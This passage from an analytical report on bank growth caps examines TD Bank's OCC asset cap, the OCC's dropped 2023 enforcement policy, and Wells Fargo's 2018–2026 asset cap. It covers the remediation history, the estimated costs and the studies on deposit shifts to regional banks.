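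The condition for lifting TD's cap is much stricter than the one Wells Fargo faced. TD's cap is due to last as long as its order does. Before the cap is lifted, all of TD's corrective actions must work, the OCC must verify them, and enough time must pass to show that the improvement lasts. Wells Fargo had to supply such proof only to end the rest of its order, which the Federal Reserve (2026) terminated nine months after lifting the cap.

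TD's exemption clause allows the OCC to suspend the cap because of unusual circumstances "at the Bank", which might not include a crisis in the wider economy. In such a crisis, the OCC might have to amend the order to grant an exemption, as the Federal Reserve did in 2020.

### The OCC's policy of 2023 and its removal in 2026

The OCC had a written policy on such measures before it capped TD. In May 2023 it added an appendix to its enforcement manual, "Actions Against Banks With Persistent Weaknesses", aimed mainly at larger and more complex banks (OCC 2023). If a bank failed to correct such weaknesses, the agency could restrict its growth, activities or dividends, or require more capital. It could then make the bank reduce its assets, sell subsidiaries or businesses, or leave some markets. The OCC said it wanted to make its decisions clearer, and Michael Hsu, its acting head, argued that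 predictable and proportionate consequences would promote strong management. In the TD order, the OCC reserves the right to impose several of the same measures if the bank's failures continue.

The OCC deleted the appendix on August 27, 2026. Its bulletin, *Bank Enforcement Actions, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), gives general reasons for revising the manual but none specific to this deletion. The agency wanted examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. It would normally give banks a chance to correct faults before taking enforcement action, and would then intervene no more than necessary. Hsu's policy had also allowed banks time to correct known faults. Under the 2026 manual, a bank that fails to comply with an order may still face fines, action against its directors or managers, or a more severe order. But the manual no longer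 singles out growth limits and forced sales as consequences of persistent failure.

The OCC can still impose a cap. The revised manual still lists limits on asset growth among the possible terms of an order under section 8(b), and the agency can still take any legally supportable action at any time. But it has narrowed the grounds on which it will act. Under a rule it issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a practice is "unsafe or unsound" only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

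A case like TD's should still qualify for an order, because breaking the law is a separate ground for one, and the OCC must issue one in certain money-laundering cases. A bank whose poor controls harmed customers without threatening its own finances would be harder to cap, unless the OCC could also show a substantive breach of the law. Wells Fargo's case was closer to the second type, but the Federal Reserve brought it, and the new rule applies to the other two agencies.

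The OCC still has another way to address serious failures of internal control at large banks. It can demand a plan of correction and, if the bank does not carry it out, issue a safety and soundness order. It must take additional measures against a bank that leaves a fault uncorrected after extraordinary growth in the previous 18 months. The OCC also acknowledges that the statute does not limit it to substantive breaches, and that its preference for pursuing only those is a choice. A future head of the agency could restore the 2023 appendix by revising the manual again, though changing the definition of an unsafe practice would require a new rule.

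The revised manual also makes orders easier to end. The OCC will terminate an order once a bank is in "substantial compliance", meaning it has met the essential requirements even if minor, isolated ones are still unmet. When checking corrections, examiners must also rely substantially on the bank's internal auditors if they rate the audit department satisfactory. These changes make sense for a bank that has fixed the underlying problem but not finished the paperwork. They are riskier where the original failure included poor auditing, as at TD, whose order lists independent testing among the deficiencies.

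The new test is looser than TD's order, which requires the bank to complete every corrective action. The manual gives TD no right to an earlier release, but the OCC kept the power to waive or terminate, in writing, any provision of the order, so it could apply the new test if it chose.

### Whether a cap should expire

Both orders were to remain in force until the regulator ended them in writing. If TD asks the OCC to change or lift a provision, the OCC's decision is final and no other body can review it. These clauses strengthen David Zaring's case for a cap that lapses unless the regulator renews it, since the regulator would have to consider at each renewal whether the cap was still necessary.

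The Wells Fargo case shows why requiring periodic renewal might be useful. The 2020 amendment stated that the bank had not yet met all the conditions for release, but not which ones remained. The order did not require the Federal Reserve to disclose even that to the public. If the cap had needed renewal every 18 months, the Federal Reserve would have had to defend it four times.

The OCC already does something similar when it sets a higher minimum capital ratio for an individual bank. To keep the requirement for more than 18 months, supervisors must state their specific concerns and get internal approval. This is weaker than Zaring's proposal, because the requirement is confidential and the manual does not make it lapse automatically. Still, the OCC evidently thinks it is practical to make supervisors justify a long-running restriction.

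The argument for an open-ended cap is that the bank cannot simply wait for it to expire. For the invented firm in the economic model, the cap costs $100 million a month, and remediation takes either 18 months at $50 million a month or 42 months at $10 million a month. Suppose the cap lapses after 12 months unless the regulator renews it until the work is complete.

| Outcome after 12 months | Total cost of working fast ($m) | Total cost of working slowly ($m) |
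|---|---|---|
| Regulator renews the cap | 2,700 | 4,620 |
| Cap lapses | 2,100 | 1,620 |

If these are the only two choices, the firm gains by working slowly only if it thinks the cap has more than an 80% chance of lapsing. If the firm could start slowly and speed up after a renewal, a lower chance would be enough to make starting slowly worthwhile. An expiry date therefore does little harm as long as firms expect the regulator to renew the cap whenever the work is unfinished.

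That expectation is hard to sustain when the regulator's leadership and policy change. The OCC announced its policy on persistent weaknesses in 2023 and dropped it a little over three years later, so a bank could reasonably hope to outlast an unfriendly regulator. New leaders who dislike caps can end both open-ended and expiring ones, but to end an open-ended cap they must issue a decision that critics can attack, while an expiring cap lapses if they do nothing. An expiring cap could also lapse because the regulator has too few examiners, even if nobody wanted it to end.

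To make a regulator more accountable without letting its delays end the cap, a rule could require it to publish at fixed intervals which conditions the firm has not yet met, and to answer any request for release by a deadline. OCC examiners already send each bank a table showing which articles of an order it has complied with. Publishing a version of that table would take little extra work, though the agency would have to disclose some findings it now keeps confidential. If the firm could also appeal a refusal, someone outside the agency could review the agency's reasons.

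## Wells Fargo under its asset cap, 2018 to 2026

From 2002 to 2016, branch staff at Wells Fargo opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for, because managers had set sales targets that many employees couldn't meet honestly. *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a staff report by Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, reports about 1.5 million such deposit accounts and 565,000 such credit card applications. In September 2016, two federal regulators and the authorities in Los Angeles imposed penalties totaling $185 million.

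The accounts had cost customers about $2.4 million in fees, so the penalties were more than 70 times what the bank had taken from them directly. Under Becker's formula, a penalty that size should deter a firm unless it thinks its chance of being caught is below about 1.3%. But the bank had gained more than the fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that Wells Fargo had presented its sales figures to investors as a core part of its success.

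The penalties also failed to fix the bank's controls. In 2017 the public learned that Wells Fargo had charged car-loan customers for insurance they didn't need and had wrongly charged mortgage applicants for delays. The bank later counted roughly 850,000 accounts charged for the unneeded insurance. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, includes an April 2017 email in which the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, proposed a deadline for victims of the fake accounts to claim compensation. Any money left over would go to charity, but only if the regulators first released the bank from their 2016 orders.

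The Federal Reserve had spent five years trying to correct the bank's risk management through confidential letters. After meeting Federal Reserve officials in October 2016, Loughlin told the board that the bank should not focus on new products and acquisitions while it had such serious weaknesses. Seven months later, the bank's wholesale division listed "drive growth" second among the five strategic priorities it presented to investors. The bank had therefore already ignored advice to put its controls before growth when the Federal Reserve imposed the cap.

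### Two rejected plans

When the Federal Reserve announced the cap on February 2, 2018, Wells Fargo (2018) said the order concerned old problems on which it had already made significant progress. Its chief executive, Tim Sloan, told analysts that the bank might meet the requirements by September 30. "I hope we do it sooner," he added, according to American Banker's 2023 retrospective, *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* The Federal Reserve later told congressional staff that Wells Fargo itself had requested the order's September date during negotiations.

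The bank submitted its first plans in April 2018. The Federal Reserve rejected them in May as so "materially incomplete" that its staff could not assess them. After two extensions, Wells Fargo sent revised plans in October, and the Federal Reserve rejected those in March 2019, citing basic gaps, errors and "illogical timeframes". The bank then said it would submit a third set by April 30, 2020, more than two years after the order.

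The order gave few details of what an acceptable plan would contain, but Federal Reserve staff met the bank's managers every week. They repeatedly explained that the plans had to cover the causes of the failures, how each new programme would work, the steps for putting it in place and who was responsible.

Sloan's forecast of when the cap would end moved from September 2018 to early 2019 and then to the end of 2019. After he left, the bank stopped giving dates.

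The Democratic staff concluded that the plans were poor partly because the bank's leaders were rushing to escape the cap. The board wanted the reforms in place by July 31, 2018, although the bank's internal auditors warned that this left too little time to test whether they worked. After the first rejection, one director asked whether the bank had "perhaps rushed the job". When an executive proposed a single plan to satisfy three regulators with overlapping demands, Sloan worried that each agency would gain a veto over lifting the cap.

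In June 2018, Sloan told three directors that the bank could resubmit its plans on time but should ask for an extension anyway. One of his reasons was to let the incoming chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, review the plans first, which would make her less likely to recommend fundamental changes. Another was to persuade the Federal Reserve that the bank cared about more than the cap. By April 2019 Norton was warning colleagues of reports that staff were cutting corners on work the order required.

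In the economic model, a firm under a costly cap works harder to satisfy the regulator, which doesn't always make the firm safe. Sloan's emails are unusually direct evidence of this problem. The cap made the bank's leaders hurry, but much of their effort went into winning the regulator's approval.

### A new chief executive

Sloan testified to the House committee on March 12, 2019, that the bank was "in compliance" with its plans for compensating customers. OCC officials privately concluded that this was inaccurate, and the agency publicly criticised the bank's progress the same day. The next day Wells Fargo disclosed that it had paid Sloan a $2 million bonus for 2018, the year of the cap. OCC staff then told the directors that he had been reluctant to hold senior executives accountable, and he announced his departure before the end of the month.

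Charlie Scharf, a former head of Visa and of JPMorgan Chase's retail bank, took over Wells Fargo in October 2019. He brought in Scott Powell to help fix the bank's regulatory problems. In September 2026 it chose Powell as its next chief risk officer, according to *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase* (Wack, 2026).

The Democratic and Republican staffs of the House committee published separate reports in March 2020, shortly after Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations into the fake accounts. They blamed different administrations for weak supervision, but agreed that the bank had repeatedly submitted inadequate plans and that its board had failed to hold managers to account. The Republican staff found the bank no closer to complying with the orders against it when Sloan resigned than when he took over in 2016. The chairs of the holding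 company's board and the main bank's board resigned within days of the reports.

The parties disagreed about whether Wells Fargo's size was the problem. Maxine Waters, the committee's Democratic chair, had called the bank "too big to manage" and wanted regulators to break it up. The Republican staff replied that it was "grossly mismanaged", pointing out that other large banks had built company-wide risk systems after the 2008 crisis while Wells Fargo left each division to run its own. Later events favour the Republican view, because the bank eventually satisfied the Federal Reserve at about the size it had in 2017. But they don't refute the narrower claim that the bank could not have fixed its problems while growing.

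### Further penalties, and release

Regulators kept finding faults while the cap was in force. In September 2021 the OCC fined the bank $250 million over its treatment of mortgage borrowers in difficulty and its failure to meet the terms of a 2018 order. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) settled with the bank for $3.7 billion. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director, said he was concerned that product launches and other growth initiatives had delayed reform. The cap limited only total assets, so it had not prevented those launches and initiatives.

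In September 2024 the bank signed a formal agreement with the OCC over the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. OCC (2024) listed deficiencies in how the bank reported suspicious activity and large cash transactions, identified its customers and checked their backgrounds. According to Wells Fargo (2024), the agreement required the OCC's acceptance of the bank's method for assessing the money-laundering risks of new offerings, and the bank then had to notify the OCC before expanding some of them.

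In a June 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Waters asked the Federal Reserve to restore the cap, citing this agreement, a CFPB lawsuit over fraud on the payment service Zelle, and a $35 million SEC fine over how the bank's advisers handled clients' cash (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2025). The lawsuit and the fine are weaker evidence about the cap because both agencies also acted against firms that were not under one. The CFPB sued JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America in the same action, and the SEC charged Merrill Lynch, which Bank of America owns.

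The money-laundering agreement is harder to explain away, because the 2018 order required better compliance across the whole firm, and more than six years later the OCC still found serious gaps in one of the main areas of compliance. Some of the other faults found in those years may have been old ones that a closer search uncovered, but at least one was new. Warren and Waters noted that the bank had paused the mortgage payments of as many as 1,600 customers without their consent during the pandemic, which began two years into the cap.

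Their letter also cited a 2025 survey by the Committee for Better Banks, in which 84% of branch workers worried about pressure to meet sales goals. The group is part of a union campaign, and the workers who answered may have been unusually dissatisfied, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole workforce. The result is still a warning, because such pressure caused the original scandal.

The Federal Reserve removed the cap less than nine months after the OCC agreement. This was consistent with the 2018 order, which didn't require a clean record. Warren and Waters wanted the cap to stay until the bank had a clean record. Outsiders could check that condition more easily than the order's, but a bank with tens of millions of customers may never meet it, and would have a strong reason to hide any faults it found.

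The Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026, after a second outside review. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that the bank then had no public consent orders outstanding. That count excludes the 2024 formal agreement on money laundering, which was not a consent order.

### How the bank stayed under its ceiling

Wells Fargo first cut the deposits it valued least. In the first quarter of 2018 it pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in direct response to the cap, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*, an article on Risk.net. Such institutions usually demand higher interest than households do. The bank kept room for deposits from consumers and for the cash companies hold to pay wages and other bills. This became a modest advantage when interest rates later rose, as analysts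 expected Wells Fargo to face less pressure than its rivals to pay depositors more.

*How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* reported that the bank also cut its cash by 34% and its miscellaneous "other assets" by 11% over the two years to the end of 2019, while expanding its reverse repo business. In a reverse repo, a bank lends money for a short time and holds securities as collateral. Cash and reverse repos both count towards total assets, so replacing cash with reverse repos can earn the bank more without using extra room under the cap.

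Between 2018 and early 2023 the bank sold several businesses, including:

- a $10 billion portfolio of student loans
- its corporate trust division, for $750 million
- its asset management division, for $2.1 billion
- a Canadian equipment-finance business, which it sold to TD Bank's parent company.

Scharf said that the bank chose these sales for long-term reasons and that any relief from the cap was a side benefit. This is consistent with how little room the sales freed under the cap. The student loans were only about half of one percent of the bank's total assets, and an asset manager mostly manages clients' money, which isn't on the bank's balance sheet.

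The bank's retreat from mortgages also had more than one cause. The OCC's 2021 order restricted it from taking over the servicing of certain home loans (collecting payments and dealing with borrowers) from other companies, according to Banking Dive. In January 2023 Wells Fargo announced that it would stop buying mortgages made by other lenders and would service fewer loans. Ending the purchases saved room on the balance sheet, but servicing loans owned by others uses little of it. The bank may have shrunk its servicing business mainly because it had repeatedly led to penalties.

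Wells Fargo could grow without adding many assets by earning more fees. It expanded its investment bank, which can earn fees by advising on mergers or helping companies sell shares and bonds. The cap still limited its growth in trading and in financing large clients, which require a bank to keep more assets on its own books.

At times the cap hardly constrained the bank. As loan demand picked up in 2021, Scharf told analysts that the bank was as open for business as anyone in lending. In late 2023 he said the cap was "not a material limitation" because of the trends in deposits and loan demand, but added, "It has been and it will be again" (Levitt, *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*). In the economic model, this means that c, the monthly cost of the cap, had fallen close to zero. A firm that considered only that month's cost would have had little reason to continue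 remediation, but Scharf expected the cap to bind again, so he still had a reason to finish it.

The cap evidently did limit the bank's growth by the end. The main banking subsidiary had 9.2% more assets in mid-2026 than a year earlier, according to EconoMonitor's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2026). Shetti (2026), in *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income*, reported that removing the cap had given the bank more room to compete for loans.

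### Whether the cap drove remediation

The cap held the attention of the bank's leaders. Less than three weeks after it began, the bank's chair, Betsy Duke, wrote that the bank's credibility and "perhaps even viability" depended on getting out of its consent orders. Scharf later said that he spent more than half his time on risk and controls. By 2025 the bank was spending $2 billion a year on that work, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs*. When the cap ended, the bank gave every full-time employee an award worth $2,000. Even Warren and Waters, who thought the cap should have been lower, called it "a valuable tool to focus the firm's leadership".

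But the cap was the same under Sloan as under Scharf, and only Scharf made lasting progress. The bank's record falls into three periods:

| Period | Managers | Cap | Progress on the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2018 | Sloan's team | No | Very little |
| February 2018 to March 2019 | Sloan's team | Yes | Some, but two sets of plans rejected |
| October 2019 to May 2025 | Scharf's team | Yes | Thirteen orders ended |

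Scharf's team began the work under the cap, so there is no comparison that would show what the cap added. The change from the second period to the third suggests that a cap achieves little without capable managers, but it doesn't show that capable managers would have done as well without a cap.

The cap could also have worked by bringing about the change of managers. Sloan kept promising investors that it would be lifted, but it stayed in place, and one director wrote after the first rejection that it "doesn't reflect well on Tim". The records of his last weeks, however, mostly concern the OCC, which had lowered the bank's management rating before the cap existed and was openly dissatisfied with his leadership. The congressional hearing added to the pressure. The Federal Reserve appears in those records mainly through a telephone call in which one of its officials asked a director whether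 the OCC was "shortening the runway" for replacing Sloan. The cap probably weakened his position, but the bank might well have replaced him without it.

Some of the remediation would have been necessary anyway, because the other orders demanded similar work. The dates on which regulators ended them, taken from American Banker's *Wells Fargo clears another consent order, now down to three*, Fortune (2024) and Banking Dive, among others, allow a rough comparison:

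| Order | Issued | Ended | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, mortgage lending (two orders) | 2011 | February 2025 | About 14 |
| OCC, former subsidiaries | 2015 | May 2025 | About 10 |
| OCC, fake accounts | September 2016 | Early 2024 | More than 7 |
| Federal Reserve, governance and risk (with the cap) | February 2018 | March 2026 | 8 |
| OCC, compliance | April 2018 | February 2025 | Nearly 7 |
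| OCC, borrowers in difficulty | September 2021 | March 2025 | 3½ |
| CFPB, 2022 order | 2022 | January 2025 | 2 to 3 |

The OCC's compliance order, which had no general cap, was issued eleven weeks after the Federal Reserve's order imposing the cap and ended more than a year before it. The two are not strictly comparable, because the Federal Reserve's order was broader and required a second review. Pressure from the cap may also have sped up the work on both. The clearest pattern is that the bank resolved newer orders faster than older ones, as Scharf noted in a Wells Fargo statement when the 2021 order ended. This pattern fits the view that his team had become better at remediation.

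A change of regulators is another possible explanation. Regulators ended six orders between 2019 and early 2024, and seven in the first five months of 2025, while a new administration was replacing the heads of several agencies. Warren and Waters suggested that the bank had begun to backslide because Donald Trump's election made removal of the cap look likely. The change of regulators may well have sped up some closures, particularly at the CFPB and the OCC.

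The change of administration is a weaker explanation for the end of the cap. Bloomberg reported in November 2023, a year before the election, that Wells Fargo's executives privately expected the cap to last into 2025. The OCC ended its order on the fake accounts before the administration changed. The Federal Reserve's governors voted unanimously to remove the cap, including Michael Barr, who had been in charge of supervision from 2022 until early 2025. *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025) described the removal as "successful remediation to the required standard" and credited focused managers, a strong board and strict supervision. It didn't mention the cap as a cause.

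The bank's spending also suggests that a harsher cap would probably not have ended the problem much sooner. InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* reported an estimate of about $39 billion in missed profits, or some $440 million a month. Remediation cost $2 billion a year, or about $170 million a month. If both figures are roughly right, doubling the remediation budget would have paid for itself if it had shortened the cap by a little over a fifth. The bank didn't double it, which suggests that more money could not have sped up the work much. The bank lacked competent managers at first, and later it needed time to build systems and show that they worked.

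The evidence suggests that the cap kept remediation a top priority for the bank for seven years, including periods when lawmakers and investors might otherwise have lost interest. There is much weaker evidence that the cap made the bank reform faster than a new chief executive and a dozen other orders would have on their own. The Federal Reserve's examination reports might resolve more of this uncertainty, but they are confidential. Warren and Waters asked for five years of them in 2025.

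### The penalty that worked, or a slow and vague one

Supporters of the cap often point to its effect on other banks. Scott Siefers, an analyst at Piper Sandler, told American Banker in 2023 that nearly every bank would "go to the ends of the earth" to avoid the same treatment. Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, thought the cap had served its purpose as a warning to the whole industry to watch its culture and incentives.

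TD Bank is a counterexample to the claim that caps deter other banks, because the failures for which the OCC capped it went on for years while Wells Fargo was visibly suffering under its own cap. TD's managers may have regarded the penalty as a one-off, since no other large bank had received it. If so, caps should deter banks more now that two large banks have received them.

Critics disagree about what went wrong, and some say the cap was too weak. Dennis Kelleher, who heads the advocacy group Better Markets, argued that after five years without a solution, regulators should consider breaking up the bank. In May 2019, one of the bank's own compliance executives told Federal Reserve staff that he would not accept any new customers if he were in charge. Under the cap, Wells Fargo could still add as many customers as it liked if it made room for their deposits, so the cap limited the harm from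 poor controls less than a freeze on new customers would have.

Others thought the cap was unfair or badly defined. Greg Baer, who heads a trade group for large banks, said the Federal Reserve should either explain where Wells Fargo stood or lift the restriction. David Zaring, the law professor who favours caps that expire, called the process "problematically untransparent" and pointed out that good risk management is a subjective standard that a regulator could hold against almost any bank.

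The criticism of the order's wording is fair, but the wording explains only part of the delay. During the first two years, the bank received weekly explanations of what the Federal Reserve wanted and still sent plans full of gaps and mistakes. The wording contributed because the Federal Reserve accepted the bank's own September 2018 deadline, which gave managers a public target. Federal Reserve staff soon considered that target unrealistic, and the board drove the work to meet it. Staff told the bank that the dates were flexible, but investors had already heard them.

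Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay in the five years after April 2020 was the bank's fault and how much was the regulator's. Scharf said the bank needed months of evidence that each improvement would last, followed by its own checks and then the regulators'. That could account for several years in a bank with so many faults. But the Federal Reserve also had little reason to hurry. Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that keeping the cap used no federal resources and that the Federal Reserve would probably be content to leave it in place indefinitely.

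## Statistical evidence on what bank caps cost and who bore it

*Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility* (Ruan and Vij, 2025) examines where the deposits that Wells Fargo turned away went, and whether they weakened the banks that received them. The working paper, which the *Review of Financial Studies* has asked Ruan and Vij to revise and resubmit, is the main statistical study of the cap. Most other figures on the cap's cost come from journalists and analysts who compared Wells Fargo with its rivals.

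### Where the deposits went

Siddharth Vij, interviewed in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025), said the cap cost Wells Fargo deposits equal to 2.2% of the total at all banks. American banks hold roughly $18 trillion in deposits, so this is about $400 billion. Capital Brief cited a Wall Street Journal estimate of the same size, which assumes that Wells Fargo's deposits would have grown at the national rate between 2019 and 2024 without the cap.

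Vij said that Wells Fargo kept the deposits of households and small retail customers and gave up larger corporate ones, many of them to regional banks. The federal government insures deposits only up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most of the money in a large company's account is uninsured, and the company has good reason to withdraw it at the first sign that the bank is in trouble.

To find out how this money affected other banks, Ruan and Vij compared banks near Wells Fargo with banks further away, because a local company that Wells Fargo turns away would naturally go to another bank nearby. According to the abstract for the University of Luxembourg's *DF Lunch Seminar with Prof. Tianyue Ruan (National University of Singapore)*, the nearby banks received an influx of uninsured deposits, particularly during the pandemic. They then lost more deposits than the more distant banks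 once the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2022, and their shares did worse after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023.

Ruan and Vij found that neither fast deposit growth in the places where Wells Fargo had branches nor a general benefit to banks from being near any large bank accounted for the movement of deposits. The pattern of departures also makes it less likely that customers left because of the fake accounts and would have done so without a cap. The scandal mostly harmed households, whose deposits the bank kept, and the influx at other banks was strongest about four years after it broke.

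Wells Fargo made room under its cap by turning away companies, while keeping the kind of customers its sales staff had mistreated. This weakens one argument for the cap, which is that it limits how many people a badly run firm can harm.

### Whether the cap weakened other banks

Uninsured deposits made banks more vulnerable in 2023. *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run* (Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer, 2023) found that uninsured deposits and unrealised losses on bonds that banks intended to hold to maturity both helped to explain which bank shares fell after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Rising interest rates reduce the market value of older bonds, but a bank can leave the loss off its balance sheet if it plans to keep the bond until the borrower repays it. The bank can survive such losses as long as its depositors stay. If many leave at once, it may have to sell the bonds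 and take the losses.

The deposits may have been partly a sign of risk-taking rather than its cause. *The Fundamental Role of Uninsured Depositors in the Regional Banking Crisis* (Chang, Cheng and Hong, 2023) showed that banks with more uninsured deposits already had riskier shares, higher profits and better-paid executives before the crisis. In its model, banks that are good at taking risks attract large depositors who also want loans. Ruan and Vij's comparison partly addresses this problem, because a bank's distance from Wells Fargo is unlikely to depend on its willingness to take risks. But among the nearby banks, those most willing to take risks may have competed hardest for the deposits, in which case the cap would have added deposits to banks that were fragile anyway.

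Congress also relaxed the oversight of many large regional banks in May 2018, less than four months after the cap began. Yilmaz (2023) studied bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that those affected by the change became more profitable and spent less on compliance, but also became riskier, both individually and for the financial system. Lighter oversight could explain some of the weakness that appeared in 2023, but it doesn't easily explain why banks close to Wells Fargo did worse than others, unless they were also more likely to be in the size range that got lighter oversight.

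The cap can't account for most of the growth in regional banks' deposits. Their combined average yearly deposits rose by about $1 trillion between 2019 and 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal figures in Capital Brief. Even if all $400 billion that Wells Fargo missed had gone to them, the other $600 billion would have come for other reasons. The study also doesn't imply that the cap brought down Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mainly technology start-ups and their investors.

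Ruan and Vij conclude more broadly that stricter regulation of large banks contributed to the fragility of smaller ones. Their evidence from Wells Fargo supports this only indirectly. A large bank under stricter capital rules can still accept another deposit if it is willing to bear the cost, whereas Wells Fargo at its ceiling had to cut something else to make room. The cap therefore probably drove away more deposits than ordinary regulation would have.

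Supervisors could have limited the damage by watching the banks that took the money, but there is little sign that they did. A study summarised by Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2025) found that supervisors downgraded the riskier banks only after interest rates had begun to rise in 2022. It also found no correlation between a bank's share of uninsured deposits and whether supervisors downgraded it.

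### How much profit Wells Fargo lost

The estimate InvestmentNews published, about $4 billion in missed profits by August 2020, equals roughly $130 million a month under the cap. The later estimate of $39 billion for the whole period implies more than $600 million a month after August 2020. If the two estimates are comparable, the monthly cost rose steeply, as one would expect when a capped firm falls further behind the size it could have reached.

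These estimates assume that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown in line with its peers, so they depend heavily on the choice of peers. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis on Risk.net, found that the other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to March 2025. JPMorgan Chase added nearly $2 trillion and Bank of America about $1 trillion. Muccigrosso reported that the investment bank Janney Montgomery Scott put Wells Fargo's growth from 2019 to 2025 at 0.5%, against 8% for JPMorgan and 6% for Bank of America. Those must be annual rates, since JPMorgan's total growth was far higher than 8%.

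A rough calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose Wells Fargo would have earned 1% a year on its extra assets, a typical return for a large American bank, and that the gap between its actual and potential size widened steadily over the seven years and four months of the cap.

| Assumed growth without the cap | Extra assets by the end ($bn) | Lost profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage as the slowest-growing peer | 360 | 13 |
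| Deposits grow at the national rate | 400 | 15 |
| Same dollar amount as Bank of America | 1,000 | 37 |
| Same percentage as the fastest-growing peer | 2,770 | 101 |

The $39 billion estimate is therefore plausible if, without the cap, Wells Fargo would have added about as many dollars of assets as Bank of America did. That assumption may overstate its growth. The law professor Jeremy Kress told Muccigrosso that Wells Fargo's shares fell by 10% to 15% relative to other banks when regulators announced their action over the scandal. Investors evidently expected the scandal to hurt the business even before the Federal Reserve imposed a cap, and comparing the bank with its peers therefore counts that damage as an effect of the cap.

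Scharf also acknowledged, in the late-2023 remarks that Levitt reported, that the cap didn't always hold the bank back. By May 2024, however, he said it was limiting the bank's corporate deposits and trading business, according to a timeline published by KFGO. Some of the bank's income also grew without a matching increase in total assets. IFR, a capital markets publication, reported that revenue from corporate and investment banking rose by 40% between 2019 and 2024, from $13.84 billion to $19.34 billion.

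However, the estimates stop when the cap ends, and some of the cost may continue. A company that moved its accounts in 2020 may never move them back. Vij expected Wells Fargo to compete aggressively for the deposits it had given up, which would cost it money even where it won them back.

The cap probably cost the bank more than its fines did. The lowest figure for the cap's cost in the table is $13 billion, while Wells Fargo agreed to pay about $11.4 billion in settlements, of which more than $2 billion was compensation for customers. About $8.1 billion of the total came from the five main cases over its treatment of customers, settled in 2016, 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022. This includes combined penalties of $1 billion in 2018, which Muccigrosso (2025), in *Wells Fargo freed from asset cap punishment imposed after fake account scandal*, listed among the bank's sanctions. The bank also settled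 with the Justice Department for $1.2 billion in 2016 over federally insured home loans, and for $2.09 billion in 2018 over mortgage loans behind securities.

Wells Fargo's shareholders bore the lost profit, though some of it went to the banks that served the customers Wells Fargo turned away. Those banks became more fragile. This additional cost fell partly on people with no connection to Wells Fargo, and none of the profit estimates include it.

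The bank's growth after regulators lifted the cap is better evidence that the cap had been binding than any comparison with peers, because it concerns the same bank under the same managers only months apart. Total assets rose by $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and passed $2 trillion for the first time, according to *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs* reported a further rise of $85.7 billion in the fourth quarter, the fastest growth among the eight American banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system, which brought growth over the six months to about 8%. Loans led the initial rise along with securities and trading assets, which a bank can buy in a day, so that rise is weak evidence of how quickly the bank won back its old depositors.

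### What supervisory action does to banks in general

Researchers have also studied larger groups of banks, because one capped bank can't show what regulators usually achieve when they act against a bank. Research summarised by Columbia SIPA found that after supervisors lowered their ratings, banks reduced their exposure to interest rate changes and held more cash or other assets they could sell quickly. The downgrades had only a small effect on banks' mix of assets. Supervisors thus seem able to make a bank reduce a specific risk without changing its business much.

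Establishing cause is hard in such studies because regulators choose to act against banks that are already in trouble. Suppose that bad loans make up 6% of lending at a group of banks when regulators issue orders against them, and 2% at other banks. Two years later the figures are 4% and 2%. The orders may have reduced the bad loans, but so may an economic recovery, which would help banks with many bad loans the most. A researcher who looked only at the later figures would wrongly conclude that orders are harmful, since the banks under orders still have twice the share of bad loans.

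Researchers can compare banks that were in similar condition before the regulator acted, but the regulator may have known something that isn't in the public accounts. An examiner who has interviewed the managers of two banks with the same ratios might issue an order against one and spare the other because the second bank's managers are already fixing the problem. The second bank would then probably have improved more even if neither had received an order.

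Yilmaz's study partly avoids this difficulty because Congress relaxed the rules for a whole class of banks, whether or not examiners thought they were improving. The increase in risk that followed is therefore stronger evidence that oversight restrains risk. But the law sorted banks by size, so anything else that affected large and small banks differently after 2018 could distort the result. The study also concerns continuous oversight of many banks, not a penalty on one.

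These results make it plausible that regulatory pressure reduces financial risk. They give weaker support for a growth cap, because Wells Fargo's finances were strong throughout and its failures were in management and the treatment of customers.

### How banks behave just below a limit

Banks manage their size to stay below regulatory thresholds. In *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, Siedlarek and Wang (2026) examined what happened when regulators moved the thresholds for stricter rules. Until 2019, one set of rules began at $50 billion in assets. Regulators then replaced it with four categories of increasingly strict requirements. Between 2016 and 2023, the clustering of banks just below $50 billion diminished, while banks clustered just below $100 billion and $250 billion, two of the new thresholds. If banks had been stopping at $50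 billion for ordinary business reasons, the cluster there should have remained.

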